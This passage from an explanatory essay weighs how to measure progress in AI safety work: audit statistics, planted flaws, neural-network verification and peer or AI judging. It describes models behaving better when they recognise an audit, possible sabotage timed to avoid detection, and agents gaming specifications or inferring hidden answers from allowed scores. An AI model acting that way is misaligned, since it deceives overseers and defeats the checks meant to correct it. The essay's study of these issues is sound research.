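An audit that finds nothing adds nothing to a count of flaws, but it is still evidence that failures are rare. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations are all clean is (1−p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

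(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean conversations | Upper bound on failure rate | Fall in bound per 100 added conversations | Uses per failure (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | | 10 |
| 300 | 1% | 3.3 points | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.033 points | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.00033 points | 10,000 |

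Every tenfold increase in testing divides the bound by ten, so returns are constant per tenfold increase. Returns per conversation diminish steeply, with each step in the table yielding a hundredth as much per conversation as the one before. If output is instead measured as the number of uses per failure that the tests can support, it grows in proportion to n, and returns per conversation are constant.

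The bound matters most where failures must be extremely rare. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing alone can't establish the reliability required of some software. For critical aircraft systems, a common target is at most one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, supporting a claim that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

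They also pointed out that a clean record gives little assurance about the future. If we start by treating every value of p as equally likely and then see n clean conversations, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n+1)/(2n+1), which is only about a half, however large n is.

#### Applying the bound to AI audits

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times a day, so 3,000 clean conversations may not be very reassuring. Retraining the model also restarts the count, because the earlier conversations were with a different model. A laboratory that finds and fixes a failure therefore needs another 3,000 clean conversations to support the same bound.

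The formula also assumes that trials are independent and that the judge detects every failure. An audit with Treutlein and colleagues' settings generates about 2,100 conversations. If none contained a failure, the bound would be 0.14%. But these conversations come from about 700 seeds. If conversations from the same seed always had the same outcome, there would be only 700 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.43%. If the judge also detected only half of all failures, the bound would double to 0.86%.

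Bowman caught all three saboteurs, but three cases are too few to show that the miss rate is low. An auditor who misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. To rule out a miss rate above 10% at the same 5% level, an auditor would have to find every one of about 30 planted flaws.

Finally, the bound applies to conversations drawn at random from the ones that matter, whereas auditors usually search for failures deliberately. Searching can be far more productive. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a user mentions a particular company, which happens in one conversation in a million. Random testing would probably need around a million conversations to find this, but an auditor who suspected it would need one. If a search finds nothing, however, no formula gives how rare failures are, and confidence depends on the auditor's miss rate.

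### Planted flaws and natural flaws

Planted flaws can be used to estimate how many natural flaws an audit missed, if auditors find both kinds at the same rate. Suppose the auditors find seven of ten planted flaws and 14 natural ones. If they also found 70% of the natural flaws, the model has 20 and six remain. But if they found natural flaws at half that rate, 35%, the model has 40 and 26 remain.

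Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour by narrow training changes a small part of the model in ways that researchers can interpret, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a flaw that emerged from ordinary training. If so, auditing research could steadily reduce the miss rate on planted flaws without reducing it much for natural ones.

There is some direct evidence that audits miss natural flaws. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment hadn't caught. METR suspected there might be more. This doesn't give a miss rate, because METR doesn't know the total amount of misbehaviour either.

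*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* suggests testing auditors on released models whose problems later became known, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. These tests would use flaws that arose naturally, but only ones that somebody eventually noticed. The auditors would also have to be unaware of the problem, which is difficult to ensure when the case is famous and an AI auditor's training data may include accounts of it.

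Sometimes a model rarely shows its planted flaw, and an auditor can hardly be blamed for missing it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance and found that only 7 cleanly showed their intended behaviour. Supposedly clean items can also contain real flaws. In two of Dong's studies, the auditor flagged such items and turned out to have found real mistakes that Dong had made in constructing them.

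### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being audited may behave better than it would in use. If it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the observed failure rate is a fifth of the true rate, and 3,000 clean conversations support an upper bound of 0.5% on the true rate instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, no amount of testing supports any bound.

Researchers measure how realistic an audit is by showing a model one transcript from the audit and one from real use, and asking which is real. The realism win rate is how often the model picks the audit, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks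 didn't change significantly. This may be because recognising an audit had little effect on cheating, or because the audits were still too easy to recognise.

More realistic audits can also lower the observed failure rate, making alignment appear to have improved when it hasn't. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), better seeds and a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. Some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the temptations had often become so subtle that models overlooked them.

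There is no standard correction for test recognition, because its effect differs between models. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* cites evidence that Claude models misbehave more when they are less aware of being tested, while some other models misbehave less. Researchers also can't see awareness that a model doesn't mention. The UK government's AI Security Institute found no instances of three Anthropic models sabotaging research, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

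#### Two ways to spend the same computing

The study of audit realism also shows how the choice of output measure affects returns to computing. In its main method, the auditor drafts each action several times, and the tested model criticises the drafts and chooses the most realistic one. Each doubling of computing raised the realism win rate by roughly the same amount, so returns diminished for each added dollar, and the win rate stayed below 50%.

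The researchers then used a similar amount of computing on longer audits with eight or nine branches per conversation. The most concerning branch contained worse behaviour than the realistic audits had elicited, but even the most realistic branch was much less realistic than those audits. Branching was therefore the better use of computing if output is measured by the bad behaviour found, and redrafting was better if it is measured by realism. Part of branching's advantage may be luck from picking the best of several attempts.

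### When the auditor or judge changes

Auditing tools improve quickly, and each improvement can make new results impossible to compare with earlier ones. Between Petri's first two releases, the number of seeds rose from 111 to 181, while the number of auditors fell from five to two and the number of judges from five to three. Anthropic has since added an option to run the tested model with its real system prompt and software. Anthropic also found slight evidence that some judges give better scores to models from their own family, so replacing a judge could change which developer's models look safest.

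When Dong added one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, the number of faulty programs it flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. The sentence took almost no effort to write. Adding it at the end of a long project would have made returns appear to rise sharply, while adding it at the start would have made them appear to diminish from then on.

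The remedy is to audit old and new models with the same auditor, judge and seeds. Anthropic did this when it compared models for Petri 2.0, and found that recent models did better than their predecessors on most dimensions. This works only while the old models are available. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of models recognizing tests, because newer models may be better at it.

### Are audits closer to real use than benchmarks?

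Defenders of audits can reply that static benchmarks have most of these problems too and are further from real use. Deployed models hold long conversations, work with files and tools, and deal with people who change tactics when refused. Petri simulates all of this, unlike a multiple-choice question about ethics. Auditing agents can also find things that nobody planned to measure. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found what the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in Claude 4 models, and nobody is likely to have written a benchmark for that tendency beforehand.

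Auditing also gives researchers a practical test of their tools. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* argues that alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work is succeeding, and proposes that auditing researchers aim to raise agents' success rates on a standard set of games. If a new method for looking inside models is useful, giving it to an agent should help the agent win. In AuditBench, some tools revealed relevant evidence in isolation but didn't help the agent, which often failed to use them or misread what they showed.

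A commenter on that proposal objects that great science comes from new ways of understanding a problem, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. The reply is that a real insight should let its discoverer solve a problem that nobody else can, even if the problem is chosen afterwards. That is a reasonable test of whether an insight is real, but estimating returns requires a continuous measure of output, which a problem chosen afterwards can't provide.

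Realism is a good reason to prefer audits to benchmarks for finding flaws, but a weaker one for measuring how often they occur, because a realistic conversation can still be unrepresentative. Anthropic itself calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment". A developer could get closer to the true failure rate by checking a random sample of real conversations, if its users' privacy allows. But those conversations exist only after people have started using the model, and the developer would still learn very little from a sample of 3,000 about failures that occur once in a million conversations.

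## Verified safety properties

Unlike an audit, a proof can cover every possible input, but only for a claim that someone has stated precisely. A verified safety property has three parts:

- The specification states what the system must do or must never do.
- The model describes the system mathematically, along with any surroundings that affect the result.
- The proof shows that the specification holds in every case the model allows.

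Repeated testing doesn't verify a claim in this sense, even when several teams get the same result. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) points out that failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that a property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose creators discarded every image that an attack with 1,000 restarts could get misclassified. Contestants still had to prove that no small change would alter the classification of the remaining images.

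### A proof about a small network

Suppose a filter is a neural network with two inputs, x and y, and it blocks a request if the score is above zero:

a = max(0, x + y)

b = max(0, x − y)

score = a − b

A harmful request has x = 2 and y = 1, so a is 3, b is 1 and the score is 2. We want to prove that changing each input by up to 0.4 can't get the request past the filter. With such changes, x is between 1.6 and 2.4 and y is between 0.6 and 1.4. So a is at least 2.2 and b is at most 1.8. The score is therefore at least 0.4, which completes the proof.

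The same method fails if we allow changes of up to 0.6. It shows that a is at least 1.8 and b is at most 2.2, which only guarantees a score of at least −0.4. But no single input gives a its lowest value and b its highest, so we can repair the proof by splitting it into two cases. If x is at least y, then b = x − y and the score is 2y, which is at least 0.8. If x is less than y, then b = 0 and the score is x + y, which is at least 1.8. The filter is therefore safe against changes of up to 0.6.

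Splitting lets us certify any radius below 1, rather than only those below 0.5, even though the filter is the same. A larger certified radius can therefore reflect a better proof method or a more robust network, much as finding more flaws can reflect a better auditor or a worse model.

Splitting can take a lot of computation because each unit that might or might not output zero can double the number of cases. Fifty such units could produce 2^50 cases, or about a million billion. The best tools in the 2026 contest combined splitting with bounds, which reduces the computation because a good bound can settle many cases at once.

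Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the verdict when an input is extremely close to the boundary.

### What to count

One could measure the output of verification research by the number of properties proved, the share of inputs certified, the size of the network, the strength of the bound, or the cost per proof. Each of these measures can improve without much gain in safety.

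#### Share of inputs certified

Ladner and colleagues report results for two image classifiers on 10,000 test images each. The property holds for an image if the classifier still labels it correctly after any change of up to 2 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Network | Correct without changes | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
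| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The narrow network has the higher certified share, but the wide one may be more robust. If all the undecided images are robust, the true shares are 72.6% for the narrow network and 74.6% for the wide one. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ran out of time, using about 830 hours of computing without certifying anything. The shares cover only the test images and their immediate neighbourhoods, so the verifier would have to be run again for a new photograph.

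#### Size of network

Brix and colleagues report that the largest networks in the 2022 contest had about 140 million parameters. The largest in 2026 had 138 million, which is no progress by size, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. One 2026 benchmark had networks with up to 68 million parameters and only five inputs that could vary, while another had vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters and 3,072 varying inputs. Even the largest network is far smaller than the four-billion-parameter student model in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

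#### Number of properties

Counting properties is probably the worst option, though it is the most tempting. If a classification is safe within a radius of 0.4, it is also safe within every smaller radius, so one proof can count as any number of properties. Claims can also be joined, so a proof about 100 images could count as 100 properties or as a single property of the whole set.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified four properties of a small circuit in a language model the size of GPT-2, including that it chooses the right closing quotation mark for each of 1,280 prompts. The checks took 66.61 seconds, or about 17 seconds per property and 0.05 seconds per prompt. These times don't include the research needed to build the circuit. Somani had to replace parts of the original model to make verification possible, so the proof applies to the modified version.

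The VNN-COMP scoring system partly corrects for this problem. In 2026 one benchmark supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, all about a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters. The benchmark with the 138-million-parameter network supplied 18. A raw count would give the first benchmark 60 times the weight of the second, so the organisers weight every benchmark equally. This changes some rankings. For example, a tool called Bright settled more problems than one called NNV (2,048 against 1,991) but finished two places below it. However, nobody has shown that the benchmarks are equally important.

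### Seven years of VNN-COMP

The contest began in 2020 with five benchmarks and eight teams. It had 12 benchmarks by 2022 and 30 by 2026, including six in a secondary track. The winner of the main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%.

It's hard to estimate returns from this record. Brix and colleagues note that the benchmarks and tools change every year and contestants tune their tools to the current benchmarks. The organisers kept one benchmark from 2020 for comparison, but by 2022 the tools had solved almost all of it, so it could no longer be used to measure much improvement. Four years later, Ladner and colleagues still list benchmarks for tracking yearly progress as an idea for future contests.

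The number of problems settled measures how well the verification tools perform, not how safe the networks are. A contestant gets ten points for either a proof or a counterexample, and of the winner's 3,164 results, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Finding a counterexample is valuable research, but it shows that the network fails the specification.

The tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for the last. They hope to eventually require a proof that a separate program can check, which would remove most of the need to trust the tool. Until then, a count of verified properties may include some that are false.

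### Strong bounds and short proofs

A proof can also establish a lower bound on a model's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64^4 (about 17 million) inputs. Shorter proofs rely on an explanation of how the model works, which here is that it pays most attention to the largest number and copies it.

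| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (at least) | Errors not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Partial explanation | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |

Using 16 times as much computing as the proof that uses the least adds 25 percentage points. Increasing computing by another factor of four million adds less than five. Returns diminish even if output is measured in halvings of the errors not ruled out. Each doubling of computing yields about 0.67 halvings over the first increase and 0.27 over the second.

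Returns to research effort are different, because finding a shorter proof takes more research. Going from the longest proof to the middle one cut the computing required by a factor of four million but weakened the bound by 4.6 percentage points. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether output is measured by computing per proof or by strength of the bound. A better explanation can also strengthen the bound with about the same amount of computing. One such refinement, to the proof that needed the least computing, raised its bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

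Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that a more complete explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) proved results about a type of layer that earlier explanations had not covered. People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically, but its bounds are informative only for single layers. For a whole model, the errors add up until the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues had identified the same obstacle, which arises because a proof has to assume that unexplained errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they rarely do. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies internal mechanisms instead, but its only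 results across several layers are for a synthetic transformer with up to four layers.

### Why proofs come in steps

An unfinished proof establishes nothing about the final claim. Suppose a team needs nine lemmas (intermediate results) and a final argument to prove a property, and each takes 100 hours. The team has proved no properties after 900 hours and one after 1,000. If each further property can reuse eight of the lemmas, it needs only one new lemma and a final argument, which take 200 hours. The team then proves five properties in the second 1,000 hours, compared with one in the first.

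The team completed ten pieces of work in each thousand hours, yet its returns appear to rise sharply. Part of the improvement is real, because the old lemmas make new properties easier to prove. But the long period with no output followed by a jump comes from counting only finished proofs, so a funder who checked after 900 hours would have seen no returns.

The best-known real case is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, estimates that the total work, including new tools and proof libraries, took about 25 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. The group thinks it could repeat the job in under ten person-years. If so, a second verified kernel would take at most 40% of the effort of the first, though the property proved would be the same.

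microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post by Gernot Heiser of the seL4 team, gives a cost of under $400 per line of code. This excludes the one-off investment in tools and libraries, so it is closer to a marginal cost than an average one. A similar but unverified kernel had cost only two to three times less.

A longer proof isn't better than a shorter one, so lines of proof aren't a reliable measure of output either. In another post, *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), Heiser criticises a comparison that appeared to show newer projects needing three to four times fewer lines of proof per line of code than seL4. The comparison mixed proofs that people wrote step by step with proofs that relied on automatic solvers, so the lines it counted didn't represent the same work.

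#### Adding up many steps

When a team works on many separate proofs, the steps in output from individual proofs average out. The proofs finished by a given time are those that needed less than that amount of time, so the shape of the total over time depends on how difficulty varies across the problems.

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects and up to 90 minutes for each. The agents had to write programs and prove that the programs met 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, completed 25 projects in the first 45 minutes and two more in the second 45. If it used all its time on the unfinished projects, it took at most 1.3 agent-hours per completed project in the first half and about 6.8 in the second. Returns therefore diminished steeply overall, although each project counted as output only once it was completed.

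The same agent proved 87.3% of all the specifications but completed only 63% of the projects. Ye and colleagues prefer to count completed projects because easy specifications inflate the first figure, and an unproved specification may hide a bug. Nine of the 16 incomplete projects had more than ten specifications left to prove, and these typically depended on the same few missing insights.

In 80 of the 82 project completions across all agents, at least one lemma also helped to prove two or more specifications. Dividing an agent's hours by the number of specifications it proved would therefore give a misleading estimate of the time needed for the next one, which might follow from existing lemmas in a minute or need a new set.

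### What AI does to the cost of a proof

AI systems have quickly become better at writing proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested them on generating programs with proofs and found success rates from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, two languages with built-in proof checking. It also reports that success at formal verification rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) verified 725 of 782 programs on another benchmark by having an agent repeatedly repair proofs that the checker rejected.

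AI can also reduce the effort verification takes by helping to build the tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, settled 98% as many problems as the winner. Two people built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They could draw on years of published methods, so inventing such a tool from scratch would have taken more work.

These results suggest that the cost per proof has fallen a lot for small programs. They can't be compared directly with seL4, since the median program the best agent wrote for *Vero* had only 65 lines. Some of the fall may also come from proving less. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), an AI system wrote Dafny programs for a standard set of coding problems, and the checker accepted 99.1% of them. But only 5.3% of the accepted programs included any postcondition, a statement of what the program's result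 must satisfy, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification.

If each of the 1,640 attempts costs $1, the cost is about $1 per accepted program, $19 per program with a postcondition and $53 per program tied to a specification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric, because the system's instructions hadn't asked for postconditions. They also note that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. Their own system required such a reference, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

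Agents can also satisfy a specification in ways its author didn't intend. In five cases, Ye and colleagues found that agents had replaced a standard algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify but less efficient. The new programs were correct because the specifications didn't mention efficiency. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms.

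### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should aim for guarantees of this kind. Society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail. The paper concludes that such systems should meet standards at least as strict, and that developers should have to demonstrate compliance above some level of risk or capability. It proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, and argues that systems built this way could still compete with other AI systems.

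The main objection is that nobody knows how to specify many of the properties that matter most. "The model never deceives its users" isn't a mathematical statement, and turning it into one would require a description of what users believe and how the model's words affect them. Even a specification that seems clear can miss the problem. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, one could try to prove that agents can't open the file of correct answers. Even if the proof were sound, agents could still learn about individual answers from the scores they were allowed to request, as they did in the experiment.

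The system around a neural network is also hard to model. Proving something about a car that contains a network requires reasoning about both, and the general-purpose tools that could describe the car handle networks badly. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network in such a tool may crash it.

Supporters can reply that a specification doesn't have to capture harm exactly. A rule that an agent can never send data outside its sandbox would block some harmless messages, but it would also rule out a class of theft. This works when developers can accept the lost usefulness, but less well for a general assistant, whose job is to send people information.

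AI may also help to write specifications. *New open tool* describes claimcheck, which has a language model translate a formal claim back into English without seeing the original requirement, then compares the translation with that requirement. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Both methods catch errors in expressing a requirement, but experts must still judge whether it was the right requirement.

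Tests need a definition of failure too, as supporters of verification can point out, but unlike a proof, a test can often work without a formal one. A judge can recognise many lies without a formula for lying, for example. For now, the case for verifying the ordinary software around an AI system, such as its sandbox and access controls, is much stronger than the case for verifying the behaviour of the AI itself.

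### When proofs are a useful unit

A count of proved properties can show how returns change if people agree on the specifications before the work begins, the properties are of similar value, and there are enough of them to smooth out jumps in the count. For example, a laboratory that needed to verify 200 components of the software that confines its agents might record how many pass an independent proof checker after each hundred agent-hours. If it counted only complete components from a fixed list, agents could not raise the count by proving only the easy specifications or by dividing one theorem into ten. Returns would have to diminish as the count approached 200, as they do near the top of any benchmark, but the laboratory could still use the curve to budget for the remaining components.

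A single large proof isn't enough to draw a curve of output against effort. The more useful figures are the effort needed to finish the proof and how much less effort the next one will need. Neither figure changes if someone rescales the output.

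## Expert judgments of importance

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem was worth proving. To find that out, one has to ask someone who knows the field. The answer can take several forms:

- A peer-review score is a reviewer's overall recommendation on a paper, for example from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept").
- A rating of importance grades a result's significance alone.
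- A pairwise comparison asks which of two results matters more.
- A forecast predicts how well an idea will work, or how much influence a result will have.
- An AI judge is a language model that does any of these in place of a person.

### What importance leaves out

A finding can be important without being difficult or containing a new idea. For example, an engineer might take an afternoon to notice that a popular test for deception has the wrong answer marked on a third of its questions. A proof about a type of network that nobody uses may take a researcher two years and be correct, novel and very difficult without being important.

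Difficulty is the most misleading of these qualities when estimating returns, because it is so closely related to effort. If judges give a result more credit for being hard to obtain, measured output will rise almost automatically with hours worked, and returns will look constant whatever the work achieved.

Review forms only partly separate these qualities. The ICLR conference's form asks about soundness, presentation and contribution. But *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a contribution as knowledge that is new, relevant and valuable, which combines novelty with importance.

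### From comparisons to a scale

Many people find it easier to say which of two results matters more than to give either a number. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a scale. It gives each result i a score s_i, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

Results with equal scores each win half the time. An analyst fits the model by finding the scores that make the judges' choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so one score can be set to zero.

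Elo ratings in chess use the same formula with a different unit, so each 400-point increase in the rating gap multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A 200-point gap therefore gives odds of √10 to 1, or about 3.16 to 1, so the higher-rated side wins about 76% of comparisons.

The data can show that the model is wrong. If experts prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the model predicts that they will prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 60% of the time, they are probably judging by more than one standard, and no single score can describe their choices.

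#### Why the scale needs an exchange rate

Even when the model fits, the gap between two results measures how reliably experts prefer one to the other, not how much more important they think it is. If every expert considers A very slightly more important than B, A wins every comparison and the gap has no upper limit. If half the experts consider A a thousand times more important than B and half think the opposite, the gap is zero.

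Comparisons alone can't show whether one great result is worth ten good ones. Suppose a judge chooses result i over result j with probability v_i/(v_i + v_j), where v is a result's value. This is the Bradley–Terry model with s = ln v, and it implies that a result with odds of 10 to 1 is worth ten times as much. But (v_i)^k/((v_i)^k + (v_j)^k) fits the same choices equally well for any positive k. If k is 2, those odds mean the better result is worth only 3.2 times as much, and if k is ½, they mean it is worth 100 times as much. To convert ratings into values, someone has to decide what ratio of values a given difference in ratings represents.

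The exchange rate also determines how returns change as effort increases. In an invented example, three equal blocks of effort raise the rating of a team's best result by 200, 100 and 50 Elo points.

| Blocks of effort | Rating | Value if 400 points mean ten times as much | Value if 200 points mean ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 200 (+200) | 3.2 (+2.2) | 10.0 (+9.0) |
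| 2 | 300 (+100) | 5.6 (+2.5) | 31.6 (+21.6) |
| 3 | 350 (+50) | 7.5 (+1.9) | 56.2 (+24.6) |

Returns diminish in rating points, stay roughly constant at the first exchange rate and rise at the second.

The obvious way to set the rate is to ask experts how many times more valuable one result is than another. Sempere (2022) tried this in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. Six researchers from the effective altruism movement each spent one to two hours comparing 15 very different research documents. Their answers varied a lot, and the same person could answer similar questions inconsistently when they were posed differently. One researcher's values covered about 5 orders of magnitude and another's covered more than 12. Even if those two had agreed on the order and relative spacing of the documents, the returns parameter r would be about 2.5 times as high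 with the second researcher's values, because they would be roughly the first's raised to the power 2.5.

### Comparing Nobel discoveries

In the best-known use of comparisons to study returns, Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field, such as the neutron and the cosmic microwave background (*Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, The Atlantic, 2018). Nanopolitan (2018), a blog that quotes their method, reports that 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by the year it was made, not the year of the prize, and calculated how often scientists would rank a discovery from one decade above one from another.

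Clancy describes the results in *Science is getting harder*. Physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developing, and lower ratings to later ones. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century were rated higher than those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half. According to ArtsJournal's summary, *We’re Spending More On Scientific Research But Are We Getting Less*, Collison and Nielsen concluded that the most important breakthroughs arrive at a near-constant rate even though science now takes vastly more time and money.

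This conclusion depends on whether their method can show that output is flat. It doesn't need an exchange rate, since a plateau shows up in any unit.

One difficulty is that the number of prizes is roughly fixed. If physicists made ten discoveries as important as the neutron every year, the Nobel committee would still award one physics prize a year, and the other nine discoveries would never enter the survey. Clancy replies that a larger pool of candidates should at least produce better winners, and that judges don't seem to think the winners have improved. This is reasonable, but how much better the winners should be depends on how much discoveries vary in importance. If importance were normally distributed, the best of 1,000 discoveries would be only slightly better than the best of 100.

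The committee also decides which discoveries are old enough to judge. Collison and Nielsen's graph stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize, a shortage they consider suggestive in itself (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, 2018). Clancy calculates that before the 1970s about 90% of prizewinning papers were less than twenty years old at the time of the award, compared with about 50% by 2015. This could mean that recent work is less important, or that the committee is working through a backlog of older discoveries before their discoverers die.

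Hindsight also favors older discoveries. A physicist in 2018 knew what the discovery of the neutron had led to, while a discovery from 1985 had had much less time to prove useful. The respondents may not be typical either. According to The Wolf Report, a newsletter critical of the survey, Collison and Nielsen approached 1,000 physicists and got 93 replies.

The survey is decent evidence that prizewinning discoveries didn't become much more important as science grew. It is weaker evidence about total output, and it offers little help in judging last month's alignment research.

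### How much do reviewers agree?

Peer review does judge recent work, and the NeurIPS conference has twice tested how consistently it does so. In 2021 the organisers sent 882 papers to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced 35% disagreement. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

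The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One set of committees chose 29 papers for a talk or other special attention, and the other set chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Those choices also depend on matters such as appeal to a broad audience. Still, if a few results account for most of the value of research, reviewers are least reliable in judging the papers that contain them.

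Authors aren't much better at judging their own papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the typical author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when the acceptance rate was about 26%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time over which was better.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the first experiment, which they ran in 2014. After adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, they estimate that half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Scores were not significantly correlated with later citations among 414 accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05), but they were among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference may be because accepted papers had a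 narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

#### Disagreement matters less for averages

Random disagreement is a less serious problem for someone estimating returns than for the author of a single paper, because it averages out over many papers. In 2014 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, so about 45% of the variation in a committee's scores was noise. Suppose a team's later papers are better than its earlier ones by a fifth of the standard deviation of these scores. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would require about 200 papers from each period. Without the noise it would still require about 110, because the papers themselves vary in quality.

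Averaging reviewers' scores doesn't remove errors the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees choosing papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

### AI judges

Language models can review far more papers than people can. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had three models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as oral presentations, which are a greater honour than posters. The table gives the median score for each group.

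| Judge | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose one block of effort takes a team's typical paper from a rejection to a poster, and a second takes it from a poster to an oral. Human scores rise by 1.33 and then by 1.17, so returns diminish slightly. Every AI judge's score rises by 2 and then stays the same, so the second block seems to add nothing.

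The comparison favours human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers became posters and orals. The NeurIPS committees rarely agreed on their top papers, so a new group of human reviewers might also have struggled to tell posters from orals.

AI reviews appear to do worse at real conferences. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sorted papers by the score from one human reviewer, then compared the remaining human reviews with reviews written entirely by AI. The AI reviews gave higher scores than the human reviews did to papers of every quality, and their scores barely rose as quality improved. The models may do better with the careful, uniform instructions that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez gave them. But if a laboratory measured its output with a judge like this, better papers would score barely higher, and its total score would depend almost entirely on how many papers it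 wrote.

### Predicting which research will work

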